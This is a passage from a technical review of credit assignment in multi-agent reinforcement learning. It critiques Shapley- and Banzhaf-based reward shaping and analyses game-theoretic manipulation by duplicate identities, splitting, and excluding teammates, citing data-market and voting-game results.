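To achieve linearity, the researchers match each coalition to an *n-step return*, which combines n actual rewards with the critic's forecast of later rewards, as in MA-POCA. The smallest coalition gets the one-step return, the next gets the two-step return, and so on. A team of M agents has 2ᴹ − 1 coalitions, so a team of three needs returns of one to seven steps.

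The researchers scale each coalition's term so that it equals the value of the whole team. If the critic is exact, every n-step return also has that expected value, so matching the coalitions to the returns in reverse order would satisfy the equations equally well.

The researchers justify the chosen order in terms of variance. They assume that the values of larger coalitions are harder to estimate because these coalitions can contain more combinations of agent types. Longer returns are also more variable under certain conditions. As evidence, the researchers show that variance during training in 5v6 was almost always higher when the team could include more outsiders. This is a reason to match larger coalitions with longer returns, but it does not determine how long each return should be. In the 2025 version of the theory, coalitions of the same size share a return, so a team of three needs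 only three returns.

The match also leaves out who belongs to each coalition. The Shapley value divides each coalition's term equally among its members and gives other agents nothing. In the algorithm, every agent's target contains all the returns with the same weights. Agent 2 therefore gets part of its credit from the return that represents agent 1 alone.

The weights do not come from the task either. In a mixture of m returns, the nth return has weight (1 − λ)λⁿ⁻¹ for n < m, and the longest return gets the remaining weight. The table compares these weights for λ = 0.85 with each coalition's actual share of the team value in two of the hand-worked tasks.

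| Coalition | Return | Weight in the algorithm | Share on task B | Share on task C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | One step | 0.15 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Agent 2 | Two steps | 0.13 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both agents | Three steps | 0.72 | 1 | 0 |

The researchers allow only positive weights, arguing that no coalition has a negative term if separate groups never earn less by joining together. This is true for two agents but not for three. When three agents work on task B, each of the three pairs has a term of 12, but the team earns only 12, so the term for all three agents is 12 − 36 = −24. In predator–prey, two predators earn 1 for a capture and a third adds nothing, so the term for all three predators is 1 − 3 = −2.

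### Whether the learned values are Shapley values

The proof relies on a theorem that only the Shapley value satisfies all the axioms. But the theorem applies to rules that divide the value of every possible game, and the algorithm learns values for only one task. For a single task, many divisions satisfy the axioms.

For example, suppose agent 1 earns 12 alone and agent 2 adds nothing. Their Shapley values are 12 and 0. In another task, both agents are needed to earn the 12, so their Shapley values are 6 and 6. If both agents always work and their observations are the same in both tasks, the tasks produce identical data. The algorithm would learn the same values in both, so it must be wrong in at least one. To tell the tasks apart, it would need data from episodes where an agent is absent or idle, or a model that predicts what happens in them.

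A shared network does not guarantee symmetry either, because it takes each agent's ID as an input and can therefore give different values to two agents that contribute equally.

The name "Banzhaf Machine" is also misleading. The method gives every agent the whole team reward. This rule satisfies symmetry and linearity, as many rules do, but it doesn't compute Banzhaf values. An agent that never adds anything has a Banzhaf value of zero, yet under this rule it gets as much as everyone else.

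### The number of coalitions

*An Axiomatic Framework* reports 127 coalitions for 8v9 and 511 for 10v11, where its own formula gives 2⁸ − 1 = 255 and 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023. The appendix repeats the lower figures without explaining them. They would be correct for seven and nine agents, the largest numbers of learners in these tasks. But the paper's counts for predator–prey (7) and 5v6 (31) include every member of the team, so the lower figures may be errors.

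The mistake would not have changed the training runs, because the researchers limited the number of returns to the length of an episode, 120 steps in 8v9 and 150 in 10v11. But they describe 8v9 as a task where the theoretical number, 127, is close to this limit, when the correct number, 255, is more than twice the limit. They acknowledge that it is unclear how to apply the theory when there are far more coalitions than steps.

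### How well the methods performed

The experiments used the same five tasks and five types of outsider as the POAM experiments. The researchers computed each measure over 128 episodes and averaged it over five training seeds.

For both POAM and IPPO, either the Shapley or the Banzhaf version performed best in every task during training. The Shapley version usually did better than the Banzhaf version, sometimes only narrowly. With IPPO, the two were about equal in predator–prey and 3s5z.

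This result is weaker than it sounds, because the claim cannot fail in four of the ten comparisons, those in 8v9 and 10v11. There, the Banzhaf version is the same as the base algorithm, because the mixture already includes returns up to the end of the episode. If the Shapley version does not win, the base algorithm's win is counted as a win for the Banzhaf version.

In 5v6, the Banzhaf version should also be nearly identical to its base algorithm if both use the same λ. When λ is 0.85, returns of 31 steps or more have less than 1% of the weight, so stopping at 31 changes little. The researchers found that learning was nearly the same with 31 returns as with 70, the full length of an episode. Yet they count the difference between the Banzhaf version and its base in 5v6 as evidence for the linearity axiom. A difference in some other setting, or chance, is a more likely explanation. In predator–prey,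 stopping at seven steps is a real change, because the seven-step return then has 38% of the weight.

The researchers also varied the number of returns directly. Setting it to the number of coalitions worked well, though it wasn't always the best choice. But most learning algorithms work better with some return lengths than with others, so this is weak evidence for a connection with coalitions. A better test would be to double the simulator's steps per simulated second. Catching the prey would then take twice as many steps, but three predators would still form only seven coalitions.

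### Unfamiliar outsiders and the efficiency axiom

The researchers tested the trained learners with two kinds of unfamiliar outsider. For *unseen conventions*, the outsiders came from the same five algorithms but different training seeds. For *unseen agent types*, the learners trained with outsiders from MAPPO, QMIX and IQL and then met outsiders from IPPO and VDN.

| Test | Versions based on POAM | Versions based on IPPO |
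|---|---|---|
| Unseen conventions | Shapley version best in every task except 10v11 | Banzhaf version competitive with the Shapley version |
| Unseen agent types | Banzhaf version as good or better in most cases | Banzhaf version generally better |

The researchers conclude that the efficiency axiom could make it harder to work with unseen types, possibly because the shaped reward uses estimated values for the outsiders in training, which may tie the learners' policies more closely to those outsiders. The experiments do not test this.

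The evidence for the conclusion is also limited. The confidence intervals are wide, partly because the scores average over different numbers of learners, and there were only two unseen types. The Banzhaf version differs from its base algorithm in only three tasks. Since α was 0.01 and the penalty was small, the comparison shows only the effect of removing a weak push towards efficiency, not how values that actually added up to the team's return would perform.

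Training with the shaped reward was unstable in the larger teams, 8v9 and 10v11. The researchers attribute this to accumulated errors, since the shaped reward includes the error in every teammate's estimated value, and each learner in 10v11 has nine teammates. Limiting how far the critic could change in one update made the POAM-based version more stable, but the IPPO-based version remained unstable. Subtracting teammates' estimated shares can therefore add noise that grows with the team, as sharing the whole reward does.

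### Changes during an episode

In both sets of experiments, the team is chosen before the episode starts, and no agent joins or is replaced during play. StarCraft units can die in battle, but neither set measures how their deaths affect the survivors' credit.

Suppose α is 1 and the designer counts an absent agent's value as zero. If agent 2 has a value of 6 and breaks down during a step in which the team earns nothing, the formula gives agent 1 a shaped reward of 0 − (6 − 0) = −6. If a new teammate with a value of 6 arrives instead, agent 1 receives 6.

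A learner would therefore gain credit when a useful teammate arrives, even if the learner did not help bring that about. If the learner can recruit teammates, this gives it an incentive to recruit them. If arrivals are random, the extra credit is the kind of noise that TOCA tries to remove. With α = 0.01, the direct effect on the shaped reward would be only 0.06 in either direction.

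## Copies and split identities: when appearing as several agents pays

A credit rule divides a team's reward among a list of agents, and someone who controls one agent may be able to add others to the list. For example, a data seller can open a second account, and the owner of a two-armed robot could register each arm as a separate agent. Whether this benefits the owner depends on the total credit that all of the owner's identities receive.

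The evidence comes from proofs about data markets and voting games and from simulated data markets, not from experiments with learning agents. The results apply to learning agents only if someone benefits from the sum of several agents' credits and can choose how many agents appear. In ordinary training, nobody collects that sum, and each copy learns only from its own credit. That signal can weaken as copies join, as it did on task A. Most of the results also assume that the extra identities leave the team's reward unchanged. A duplicate dataset meets this condition, but a second robot usually doesn't, because it does some work of its own.

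### Copying a member

In *A Marketplace for Data*, Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar (2019) design a market that trains a prediction model on sellers' data and divides the buyer's payment among the sellers. Suppose sellers A and B offer identical data, so the model is as accurate with one dataset as with both. As in task A, the Shapley value gives each seller 1/2 of the payment. If seller A also sells the same data under a second name, there are three identical datasets and each gets 1/3. Seller A then collects 2/3 and seller B 1/3, although the model is no more accurate.

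Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, study copying under a whole family of credit rules, the *semivalues*. A semivalue is a weighted average of what a member adds to each possible group of the others, with weights that depend only on the group's size. If z(c) is the average amount that a member adds to a group of c others in a team of n, its credit is

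$$\varphi=\sum_{c=0}^{n-1}\alpha_c\,z(c)$$

The Shapley value gives every group size the same total weight, 1/n. The Banzhaf value gives every group the same weight, so middle sizes get more total weight because there are more groups of those sizes. The difference reward for removing an agent puts all the weight on the largest group.

Han and colleagues assume that members have diminishing returns, meaning that a member never adds more to a group than to a smaller group within it. They also assume that a copy adds nothing to a group that already contains the original or another copy. The owner's total is then a weighted sum of the same z(c) as before, and copying changes only the weights.

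In their example, a member of a team of three adds 3 when it works alone, 2 on average when it joins one other member, and 1 when it joins both others. The table shows the owner's total as the number of copies grows.

| Credit rule | No copies | One copy | Two copies | Very many copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 2 | 2.33 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Banzhaf value | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Difference reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

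Under the Shapley value, only the first of the owner's identities to arrive adds anything. With more copies, the first one tends to arrive earlier, when fewer others are present and it adds more. In the example, the weights for arriving after zero, one or two others therefore shift from 1/3 each to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Han and colleagues prove that the owner's total never falls as copies are added, and that it approaches what the member could earn alone. The first added copy brings the largest gain.

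Under the Banzhaf value, an identity adds something only to groups that contain none of its copies. One copy halves the share of such groups but gives the owner two identities, so the owner's total stays the same. In general, k copies multiply the total by (k + 1)/2ᵏ, which is 3/4 for two copies. This argument does not assume diminishing returns, so one redundant copy leaves the total unchanged in any team.

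The difference reward drops to zero after one copy, as on task A. Disguising the copies with small changes has little effect on these results. If each altered copy adds at most ε to a group that already contains another, k copies bring the owner at most (k + 1)ε more than exact copies would.

Han and colleagues also give an exact test for whether a semivalue resists copying. A semivalue passes if copying does not increase its total weight on groups of size p or smaller, for any p. The Shapley value fails, while the Banzhaf value and the difference reward pass.

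Value decomposition can reward copying too. In the additive fit for task A, each agent's value for working was 7.5 in a team of two and 5 in a team of three, so someone who controlled one of two agents could add a copy and raise their total from 7.5 to 10. COMA's credit gives no such advantage, because it averages to zero for every agent.

### The price of the Banzhaf value

Banzhaf credits need not add up to the team's reward. The table shows what happens to the two sellers who have identical data when the buyer's payment is 1.

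| A's identities | A's total | B's credit | Sum of credits | A's share if the credits are rescaled to sum to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

A gains nothing from the first copy, but B loses half its credit, and a quarter of the payment goes to nobody. A seller could therefore hurt a competitor without losing any credit itself. Rescaling the credits to pay out the full amount would give the same shares as the Shapley value, so A would again gain by copying.

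For an algorithm that uses credit only to adjust policies, the missing quarter may not matter, since difference rewards do not add up either. (The neutrality result does not apply to the Banzhaf Machine, which does not compute Banzhaf values.)

Agarwal and colleagues reduce the Shapley value of sellers whose data resembles other data on sale. They multiply each seller's value by exp(−λs), where s is the sum of the similarities (each from 0 to 1) between that seller's dataset and all the others. With λ = ln 2, the two honest sellers get 1/4 each. If A adds a copy, its total falls to 1/6. The penalty removes the incentive to copy, but it leaves half the payment undistributed even when nobody copies.

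This penalty would suit many teams poorly because similar agents are not always redundant. On task C, two identical fruit pickers each earn 4 from separate trees. If the designer measured similarity by comparing policies, the penalty would cut each picker's credit to 2, although neither duplicates the other's work.

### Splitting a member into parts

An owner can also divide one member's resources among several identities. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) gives an example with two data providers, A and B, whose data is useful only in combination. Each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If A divides its data between two accounts and the model needs all three datasets, each of the three accounts gets 1/3, so A's total rises to 2/3. This could happen if, for instance, A held both halves of a set of translated sentences.

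Splitting can also lower the owner's total, depending on what the parts can do. The table shows A's total Shapley value after it appears as two identities, compared with 1/2 in both tasks beforehand.

| Task | Either identity can do A's job | A's job takes both identities |
|---|---|---|
| A or B is enough | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| The team needs A and B | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The top-left cell is the copying example, and the bottom-right cell is Burnat and Davidson's example. In the bottom-left cell, A's identities can replace each other but nobody can replace B, so one of A's identities adds something only if it arrives after B and before the other identity. This happens in one of the six orders. In the top-right cell, one of A's identities adds something only if it completes A's job before B arrives, which also happens in one of the six orders. The Banzhaf value leaves A's total at 1/2 in all four cells.

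The original team values v(S) do not determine which column applies, because they don't measure what part of a member could do alone. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014) points to a solution by Yokoo and colleagues (2005), who described each member by a set of skills and assigned values to sets of skills. An analyst can then use the skills each new identity brings to calculate its contribution.

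### How much a split can change

Aziz and colleagues study the special case of weighted voting. Each player has a weight, and a group wins if its total weight reaches a quota. The weights could be votes in a parliament or the lifting strengths of robots raising a heavy object. The table starts with three players of weight 2, each with a credit of 1/3, and shows the combined credit a player gets after splitting into two players of weight 1.

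| Quota | Shapley value after the split | Rescaled Banzhaf value after the split |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Splitting into more identities can do more damage. Suppose the quota is N + 1 and two players each have weight N, so neither can win alone and each has a Shapley value of 1/2. One of them splits into N players with one vote each. Even together, these small players are one vote short of the quota, but any one of them can win with the remaining large player.

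A small player therefore changes the result only if it comes second, right after the large player. The large player comes first in 1/(N + 1) of all orders, so the small players together receive 1/(N + 1) of the credit. For N = 9, splitting cuts the owner's credit from 1/2 to 1/10. The large player gets the other 9/10 because it is now the only member the group cannot replace.

Aziz and colleagues prove that splitting into two identities can multiply a player's total Shapley value by at most 2n/(n + 1) in a game with n players. Each order in which the original player tips the result corresponds to at most 2n orders in which one of its two new identities does. The total number of orders grows from n! to (n + 1)!, a factor of n + 1, so the player's share of them grows by at most 2n/(n + 1). The bound is reached when a win requires every player, because splitting then raises the player's total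 credit from 1/n to 2/(n + 1).

The possible loss is larger than the possible gain, because in a game with n players, a split into two can divide the owner's total credit by as much as (n + 1)/2. With ten players, the best split multiplies the owner's credit by 1.82, and the worst leaves 18% of it. Splitting into more identities can bring larger gains. Burnat and Davidson calculate that if a team needs all n members, splitting one of them into k necessary parts multiplies that member's total credit by nk/(n + k − 1). For ten members and five parts, this is 3.6.

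The results for the Banzhaf value depend on whether the credits are rescaled to sum to 1. Aziz and colleagues rescale them, but Han and colleagues do not. In a game with a quota of 5, one player of weight 2 and four of weight 1, the largest player can split into two players of weight 1. Their combined Shapley value is 1/3, down from 2/5 before the split, but their combined rescaled Banzhaf value is also 1/3, up from 5/17. The combined raw Banzhaf value stays at 5/16. Aziz and colleagues' proof implies that no split into two changes this raw total, so every change in the rescaled value comes from changes in the other players' scores.

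Merging two players reverses these effects. In a game with two players of weight 1 and two of weight 2, merging the weight-1 players doubles their joint Shapley value from 1/6 to 1/3 if the quota is 5, but lowers it from 1/2 to 1/3 if the quota is 6. A takeover is different because the buyer keeps all the combined credit. Aziz and colleagues report that taking over another player's weight always benefits the buyer under the Shapley value, but not always under the rescaled Banzhaf value.

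Aziz and colleagues prove that deciding whether any profitable split exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves this problem efficiently in every case. They show that solving it can require deciding whether a list of numbers divides into two sets with equal sums, a standard hard problem.

However, this is weak protection against manipulation. The problem is tractable if the weights are not too large, and small teams are easy to check. An owner could also try a split and see whether the total credit rises, which is probably how a learning agent would discover a beneficial split.

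### Fair shares and false names

Burnat and Davidson use their splitting example to prove a general theorem. No credit rule can give every submitted identity exactly its Shapley value and also guarantee that no owner gains by replacing one identity with several. The proof takes only a few steps:

1. Suppose a rule always gives each identity its Shapley value.
2. Apply it to a team that needs both A and B. A gets 1/2.
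3. Let A split into two identities, both of which the team needs. Each of the three identities now gets 1/3.
4. A controls two of them and collects 2/3, so it has gained by splitting.

The theorem holds even if every group's value is 0 or 1 and adding members never lowers it. Only the Shapley value meets the first condition, so the theorem shows that the Shapley value is open to manipulation but does not rule out other ways of dividing the reward.

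Agarwal and colleagues prove more generally that if sellers are anonymous, no rule can both pay out the full amount and prevent gains from copying. Suppose there are three identical datasets. A rule that treats them equally and pays out everything must give each one 1/3. The market operator cannot tell whether they come from three sellers or from two, one of whom has made a copy. If there are only two, the seller who made the copy gets 2/3 instead of the 1/2 they would have received by reporting honestly.

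Both arguments assume that identities are free. Burnat and Davidson note that a fee for each extra identity would limit how many an owner creates. In the example where the team needs everyone, the second identity adds 1/6 to A's total and the third adds 1/12, so with a fee of 0.1 per extra identity, A would stop at two identities in total. The small penalty in Baton Pass for every agent present has a similar effect.

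### Grouping identities before dividing the credit

Burnat and Davidson's remedy is to treat identities that seem to belong together as a single member. It works as follows:

1. **Look for links.** The program compares the submitted data and links items that are identical or very similar, or that have the same recorded source.
2. **Form groups.** Items connected by a chain of links belong to the same group.
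3. **Remove duplicates.** The program keeps one representative of each set of identical items, so that copies do not influence the trained model more than the original would.
4. **Divide credit among groups.** It calculates the Shapley value, or another semivalue, with the groups as members.
5. **Divide credit within each group.** It shares each group's credit among the identities in that group.

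The method prevents any gain if the manipulation leaves the groups and their representatives unchanged, and the division within each group gives the owner the same total share as before.

These conditions can fail even in the simplest copying example. If A and B have identical data, a program that compares data puts all of A's and B's identities in one group. Dividing the group's credit equally among its identities gives A 1/2 of the credit with one identity and 2/3 with two, the same as without grouping. The program needs information about who owns each identity, which anonymous sellers do not provide.

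Burnat and Davidson tested the method in a simulated market with eight data providers, each with 60 examples for training a classifier. One provider tried to increase its payment. The table shows that provider's total payment divided by what it would have earned honestly, averaged over 50 runs.

| Manipulation | Shapley value, no grouping | Raw Banzhaf value, no grouping | Shapley value, grouped by similarity | Shapley value, grouped by true owner |
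|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split into three, no shared examples | 1.60 | 0.93 | 1.61 | 1.00 |
| Exact copies under several names | 1.74 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Near-copies under several names | 1.74 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Grouping by similarity removed the gain from copies but not from pure splits, since the parts had no examples in common. Only grouping by true owner removed both. The raw Banzhaf value made all three manipulations unprofitable without any grouping, so a designer who doesn't need the credits to add up to the total may not need to identify owners. Difference rewards also fell on average, but they varied so much between runs that they would be an unreliable basis for payment.

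### When the grouping is wrong

Grouping unrelated providers can be worse than not grouping at all. The researchers added random errors to the true groups and divided each group's credit equally among its identities. The manipulator's gain rose only to 1.13 when the program missed 40% of the true links, but it reached 2.46 when the program wrongly linked 40% of the unrelated pairs. Without any grouping, the gain was 1.71.

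The equal division within groups explains much of this. If every identity is in one group, a provider with three of the ten identities gets 3/10 of the credit. With one identity out of eight, it would have got 1/8, so its gain is 2.4, close to the measured value. Dividing the credit according to the number of distinct examples each identity supplied worked better. With 20% false links, it reduced the gain from 1.80 to 1.38.

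The right similarity threshold also depended on the data. For news articles, thresholds of up to 0.90 prevented gains from near-copies, while 0.95 was too strict and let the manipulator gain 1.78. For one set of photographs, thresholds of 0.90 or more worked. The researchers developed a way to predict a safe range and tested it on a second set of photographs, STL-10. As predicted, the manipulator gained nothing at thresholds of 0.80 or higher, but it gained 2.00 at 0.65 and below.

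This is good evidence that the method can predict when grouping will do harm, but it doesn't show that grouping helps, because near-copies brought no gain on STL-10 even under the ordinary Shapley value.

Similarity would be even less reliable evidence that two learning agents have the same owner. Many methods for teams that change size train all agents with one shared network, so comparing policies would put the whole team in one group. Removing duplicates would also be a mistake if the copies do useful work. Two fruit pickers with the same policy earn 8 on task C, but one alone would earn only 4.

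A designer could instead group agents by a record of who controls them, and value each group by what all its agents earn together. This would remove the owner's gain from a pure split or a redundant copy, while still giving credit for any extra work a copy does. The group's credit would not show which of its agents had been useful, so training them individually would require dividing that credit among them.

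## Letting teammates in and keeping them out

A newcomer can lower the credit of the agents already in a team, whether it is a redundant copy or does useful work. The existing members may then gain credit by keeping out a useful newcomer, even though the team would earn more with it. In other teams, a newcomer raises everyone's credit.

Suppose all agents are identical and all of them work. The table shows, for four tasks, how much credit each of two incumbents gets before and after a third agent joins.

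| Reward of teams of one, two and three | Shapley value, each | Difference reward, each |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 12, 15 | 6 → 5 | 12 → 3 |
| 1, 4, 9 | 2 → 3 | 3 → 5 |
| 0, 12, 21 | 6 → 7 | 12 → 9 |
| 10, 12, 16 | 6 → 5.33 | 2 → 4 |

In the first task, the newcomer adds 3 to the team's reward but has a Shapley value of 5. The other 2 come from the incumbents, whose Shapley values each fall by 1. Their difference rewards fall much further because the team could now lose either of them and still earn 12. In the second task, each agent adds more than the one before, and the incumbents gain under both rules.

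The Shapley value of identical agents is an equal share, so it rises if the newcomer adds more than the current average. Lim (2026), in *Stable Allocations, Unstable Payment Paths*, states the condition under which equal shares never fall when agent j joins a group S:

$$\frac{v(S\cup\{j\})}{|S|+1}\ge\frac{v(S)}{|S|}$$

Difference rewards rise if the newcomer adds more than the previous arrival. In the third task, the newcomer adds 9, more than the average of 6 but less than the 12 the second agent added. Incumbents would therefore welcome it under the Shapley value but not under difference rewards. The fourth task reverses these preferences.

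If the agents differ, the answer depends on whether they are complements or substitutes. The test is again what j adds to a group S when i is present, minus what j adds when i is absent. *The Shapley Group Value* (Flores, Molina and Tejada, 2014) calls this the second-order difference and writes it as Δ²ᵢⱼ(S).

When j joins, incumbent i's difference reward changes by Δ²ᵢⱼ(S), where S is everyone else in the team. Its Shapley value changes by a weighted sum over all groups S of the others,

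$$\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{(|S|+1)!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{n!}\,\Delta^2_{ij}(S)$$

where N is the enlarged team and n is its size. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly j and the members of S arrive before i. If j arrives after i, it doesn't affect what i adds. In the first task, the second-order difference is +12 with no other agent present and −9 with one. The weights are 1/6 and 1/3, so the change is 2 − 3 = −1.

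Swapping i and j leaves the sum unchanged, so under the Shapley value, an incumbent and a newcomer each lose the same amount from the other's presence.

### Rules under which nobody loses

Sprumont (1990), in *Population monotonic allocation schemes for cooperative games with transferable utility*, introduced a name for credit rules that never give incumbents this reason to object. A *population monotonic allocation scheme* gives each member i of each possible team S a credit xᵢ(S) such that

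$$\sum_{i\in S}x_i(S)=v(S)\qquad\text{and}\qquad x_i(S)\le x_i(T)\ \text{ whenever } i\in S\subseteq T$$

The credits add up to each team's value, and no member's credit falls when the team grows.

The Shapley value is such a scheme in every convex game, where an agent adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller one within it. Deleting the agents outside the smaller team S from any order of the larger team T never adds agents ahead of i, so i contributes no more than before. Averaging over all orders therefore gives i at least as much credit in T as in S. Difference rewards don't fall when the team grows in a convex game either, but they fail the first condition. In the task that pays 1, 4 and 9, three difference rewards of 5 add up to 15, while the team earns only 9.

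Some tasks have no population monotonic scheme. According to *Population Lorenz-monotonic allocation schemes for TU-games* (Izquierdo Aznar, Montes and Rafels, 2024), Sprumont proved this for glove games, in which only matching pairs are worth anything. Suppose a driver and a loader can deliver a parcel worth 1, and neither can do anything alone. If a second loader joins, the team still earns 1. Either loader could have formed a pair with the driver, and no pair's credit may fall, so the driver and each loader must have at least 1 between them. That leaves nothing for the other loader, so both loaders get 0 and the driver gets 1. Because the first loader's credit cannot have fallen to 0, it must already have been 0 in the original pair, where the driver had the full 1. If a second driver joins the original pair instead, the same argument shows that the loader must have had the full 1 in that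 pair. The driver and loader cannot both have had the full 1, so any rule that divides the whole reward will lower some incumbent's credit when someone joins.

With one driver and two loaders, a scheme does exist, and it gives all the credit to the driver. The Shapley value instead gives the driver 2/3 and each loader 1/6. A loader paired with the driver has 1/2, so it loses 1/3 when the second loader arrives. If the two loaders are there first and the driver arrives last, nobody loses. *Population monotonic path schemes for simple games* (2010) studies how Shapley credits change along a single path, meaning one particular order in which the group grows.

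Norde and Reijnierse (2000) give necessary and sufficient conditions for a population monotonic scheme to exist. Such a scheme ensures that no group could earn more by leaving than its members receive in the full team, which game theorists call being in the *core*. However, an allocation can be in the core without being population monotonic. *Population monotonic allocation schemes on externality games* describes a class of games in which this is true of the Shapley value.

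If teams of one, two and three identical agents earn 4, 6 and 15 and split the reward equally, each agent receives 4, 3 and 5 respectively. An agent would lose credit by leaving the team of three, but a lone agent would also lose credit by admitting a second. If the lone agent considers only one arrival at a time, the team never reaches three.

### Newcomers that would rather wait

One way to protect incumbents is to give each newcomer credit for exactly what it adds on arrival and leave everyone else's credit unchanged. An agent's average credit over all arrival orders is its Shapley value. But Lim shows that agents may refuse to join early under this rule. Suppose teams of one, two and three agents earn 1, 4 and 9. The first agent to join receives 1. If it let another agent go first, it would be equally likely to receive 3 or 5, an average of 4.

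Lim proves that this problem arises in every convex game except those where each agent adds a fixed amount regardless of who else is present. When agents add less to larger groups, nobody gains by waiting. Newcomers therefore have the most reason to wait in the tasks where incumbents most welcome them.

The remedy is to split what each new agent adds between that agent and the incumbents. In the same task, the second agent adds 3. It receives 2, and the incumbent receives 1. The third agent adds 5. It receives 3, and each of the two incumbents receives 1. Every agent ends up with 3, whatever order they join in. By Lim's formula, this split is also the smallest adjustment that makes every agent willing to join immediately while keeping the Shapley totals.

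A similar transfer would not satisfy the incumbents in the task with rewards of 0, 12 and 15, because each would have to give up 1 for the third agent, which adds only 3, to receive its Shapley value of 5.

Credit adjustments that encourage agents to join can also reward agents that contribute nothing. In another of Lim's examples, two agents produce the entire reward and a third adds nothing. If existing teammates must share equally whatever the newcomer does not receive, the smallest adjustment that makes everyone willing to join gives the third agent positive credit, so the productive pair would be better off without it.

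### Making one teammate depend on another

Agents can also gain credit by controlling when a teammate's contribution counts, without removing anyone from the team. *Collusion, Exclusion, and Inclusion in Random-Order Bargaining* (Segal, 2003) studies this under *random-order values*, rules that average what an agent adds when it joins, across different orders of arrival. The Shapley value is the random-order value that weights every order equally.

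The contracts are between two agents, i and j:

- **Exclusion** lets i block j's contribution until i has arrived.
- **Inclusion** lets i use j's resources as soon as i arrives, even if j would have come later.
- **Collusion** does both, so that i always brings j along.

The table gives sufficient conditions, based on the 2003 paper and its working-paper version, Segal (2000), for each contract to raise the joint credit of i and j. These conditions must hold for every other agent k and every group S that does not contain i, j or k. The last two columns show the joint gain in Shapley value for two members of a team of three identical agents.

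| Contract | When it pays | In symbols | Teams earn 0, 12, 15 | Teams earn 1, 4, 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | Without i, j and the others are complements | Δ²ⱼₖ(S) ≥ 0 | +2 | +1/3 |
| Inclusion | With i present, j and the others are substitutes | Δ²ⱼₖ(S ∪ {i}) ≤ 0 | +1.5 | −1/3 |
| Collusion | The presence of i makes j and the others less complementary | Δ²ⱼₖ(S ∪ {i}) − Δ²ⱼₖ(S) ≤ 0 | +3.5 | 0 |

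The full team earns the same reward with or without a contract, so k loses whatever i and j gain. In the first task, k normally receives 12 if it arrives second, after j. Under the exclusion contract, j's contribution doesn't count until i arrives, so the 12 goes to i instead. This happens in one of the six orders, so k loses 2 on average.

The gain goes to i, whose credit rises from 5 to 9 while j's falls from 5 to 3, so j would agree only if i compensated it. But a robot that held the only map of a building might make its teammates depend on it without their consent. Under difference rewards, i would gain even more. If j can do nothing without i, removing i leaves k effectively alone, and i's difference reward rises from 3 to 15.

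Collusion can also leave a useful outsider with no credit. If the driver and one of the two loaders always arrive together, their joint Shapley value rises from 5/6 to 1 and the other loader's falls from 1/6 to 0. This matches a result by Segal that Flores and colleagues report. If a firm is indispensable to its workers, the firm and one worker gain jointly by merging when that worker is a substitute for the others.

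### When an incentive changes behaviour

A credit rule can affect team membership only if an agent can admit or exclude others and that agent's training signal depends on the result. Suppose teams of one, two and three agents earn 0, 12 and 15 respectively, and one of two incumbents decides whether to admit a third agent. The table compares the training signals that incumbent could receive.

| Training signal | Admit | Refuse |
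|---|---|---|
| Full team reward | 15 | 12 |
| Shapley value in the resulting team | 5 | 6 |
| Difference reward, removing the agent after its decision | 3 | 12 |
| Difference reward, removing the agent before its decision | 15 | 12 |
| Counterfactual baseline, if the agent admits half the time | 1.5 | −1.5 |

An agent that receives the full team reward has no reason to exclude a productive newcomer. Admission also scores higher under the counterfactual baseline, because the baseline subtracts the same 13.5 from the team reward whichever action the agent takes.

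The two difference rewards disagree because they compare the team with different alternatives. If the designer removes the agent after it admits the newcomer, the newcomer stays and earns 12 with the other incumbent. Admitting the newcomer therefore raises the amount the formula subtracts, so Wolpert and Tumer's guarantee that a higher difference reward means a higher team reward no longer applies. If the designer removes the agent before the decision, and nobody else would have admitted the newcomer, the other incumbent is alone and earns 0. The subtracted amount is then the same for both actions, and the agent gains by admitting the newcomer.

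A designer could therefore train membership actions with the team reward, or with a difference reward computed from before the decision. Shapley values could still be used to record who contributed.

An agent can learn to refuse newcomers even when it receives the full team reward. This is the right choice if the newcomer would lower the team's reward overall. But a newcomer that is still learning may lower the reward only at first, and refusing it can be a mistake because the incumbent may learn to do so before the newcomer becomes useful.

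### Agents that learn to choose partners

Bachrach and colleagues (2020), in *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained self-interested agents to form teams and agree on how to divide the reward. The trained agents beat hand-written negotiating programs, and their agreements were consistent with fair divisions from cooperative game theory. The experiment used the Shapley value to judge the agreements, while the agents learned from the shares they negotiated.

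In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2020) let agents choose partners for the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Although the agents sought only their own reward, they learned to cooperate and retaliate against defectors. Partner choice can therefore discourage harmful behaviour, which is different from shutting out a useful agent to protect one's own credit.

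Neither experiment trains agents on difference rewards or Shapley values, so neither tests whether these signals teach agents to exclude productive newcomers. A researcher could test this directly with the admission task above by training the incumbent on each signal in turn and counting how often it refuses the newcomer.

### Contacting agents according to predicted credit

A system made of several language models also has to decide which of them to involve in a task, since every call costs time and money. Eslami (2026), in *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems*, proposes to base this decision on the credit that each agent is likely to earn. The value of a group C is its performance V(C), less the cost cᵢ of calling each member:

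$$U(C)=V(C)-\sum_{i\in C}c_i$$

Before and during a task, a predictor estimates each agent's Shapley value under U from the task, the agent's record and the agents already active. The chance of contacting agent i is

$$P(\text{contact } i)=\sigma(\hat\varphi_i)$$

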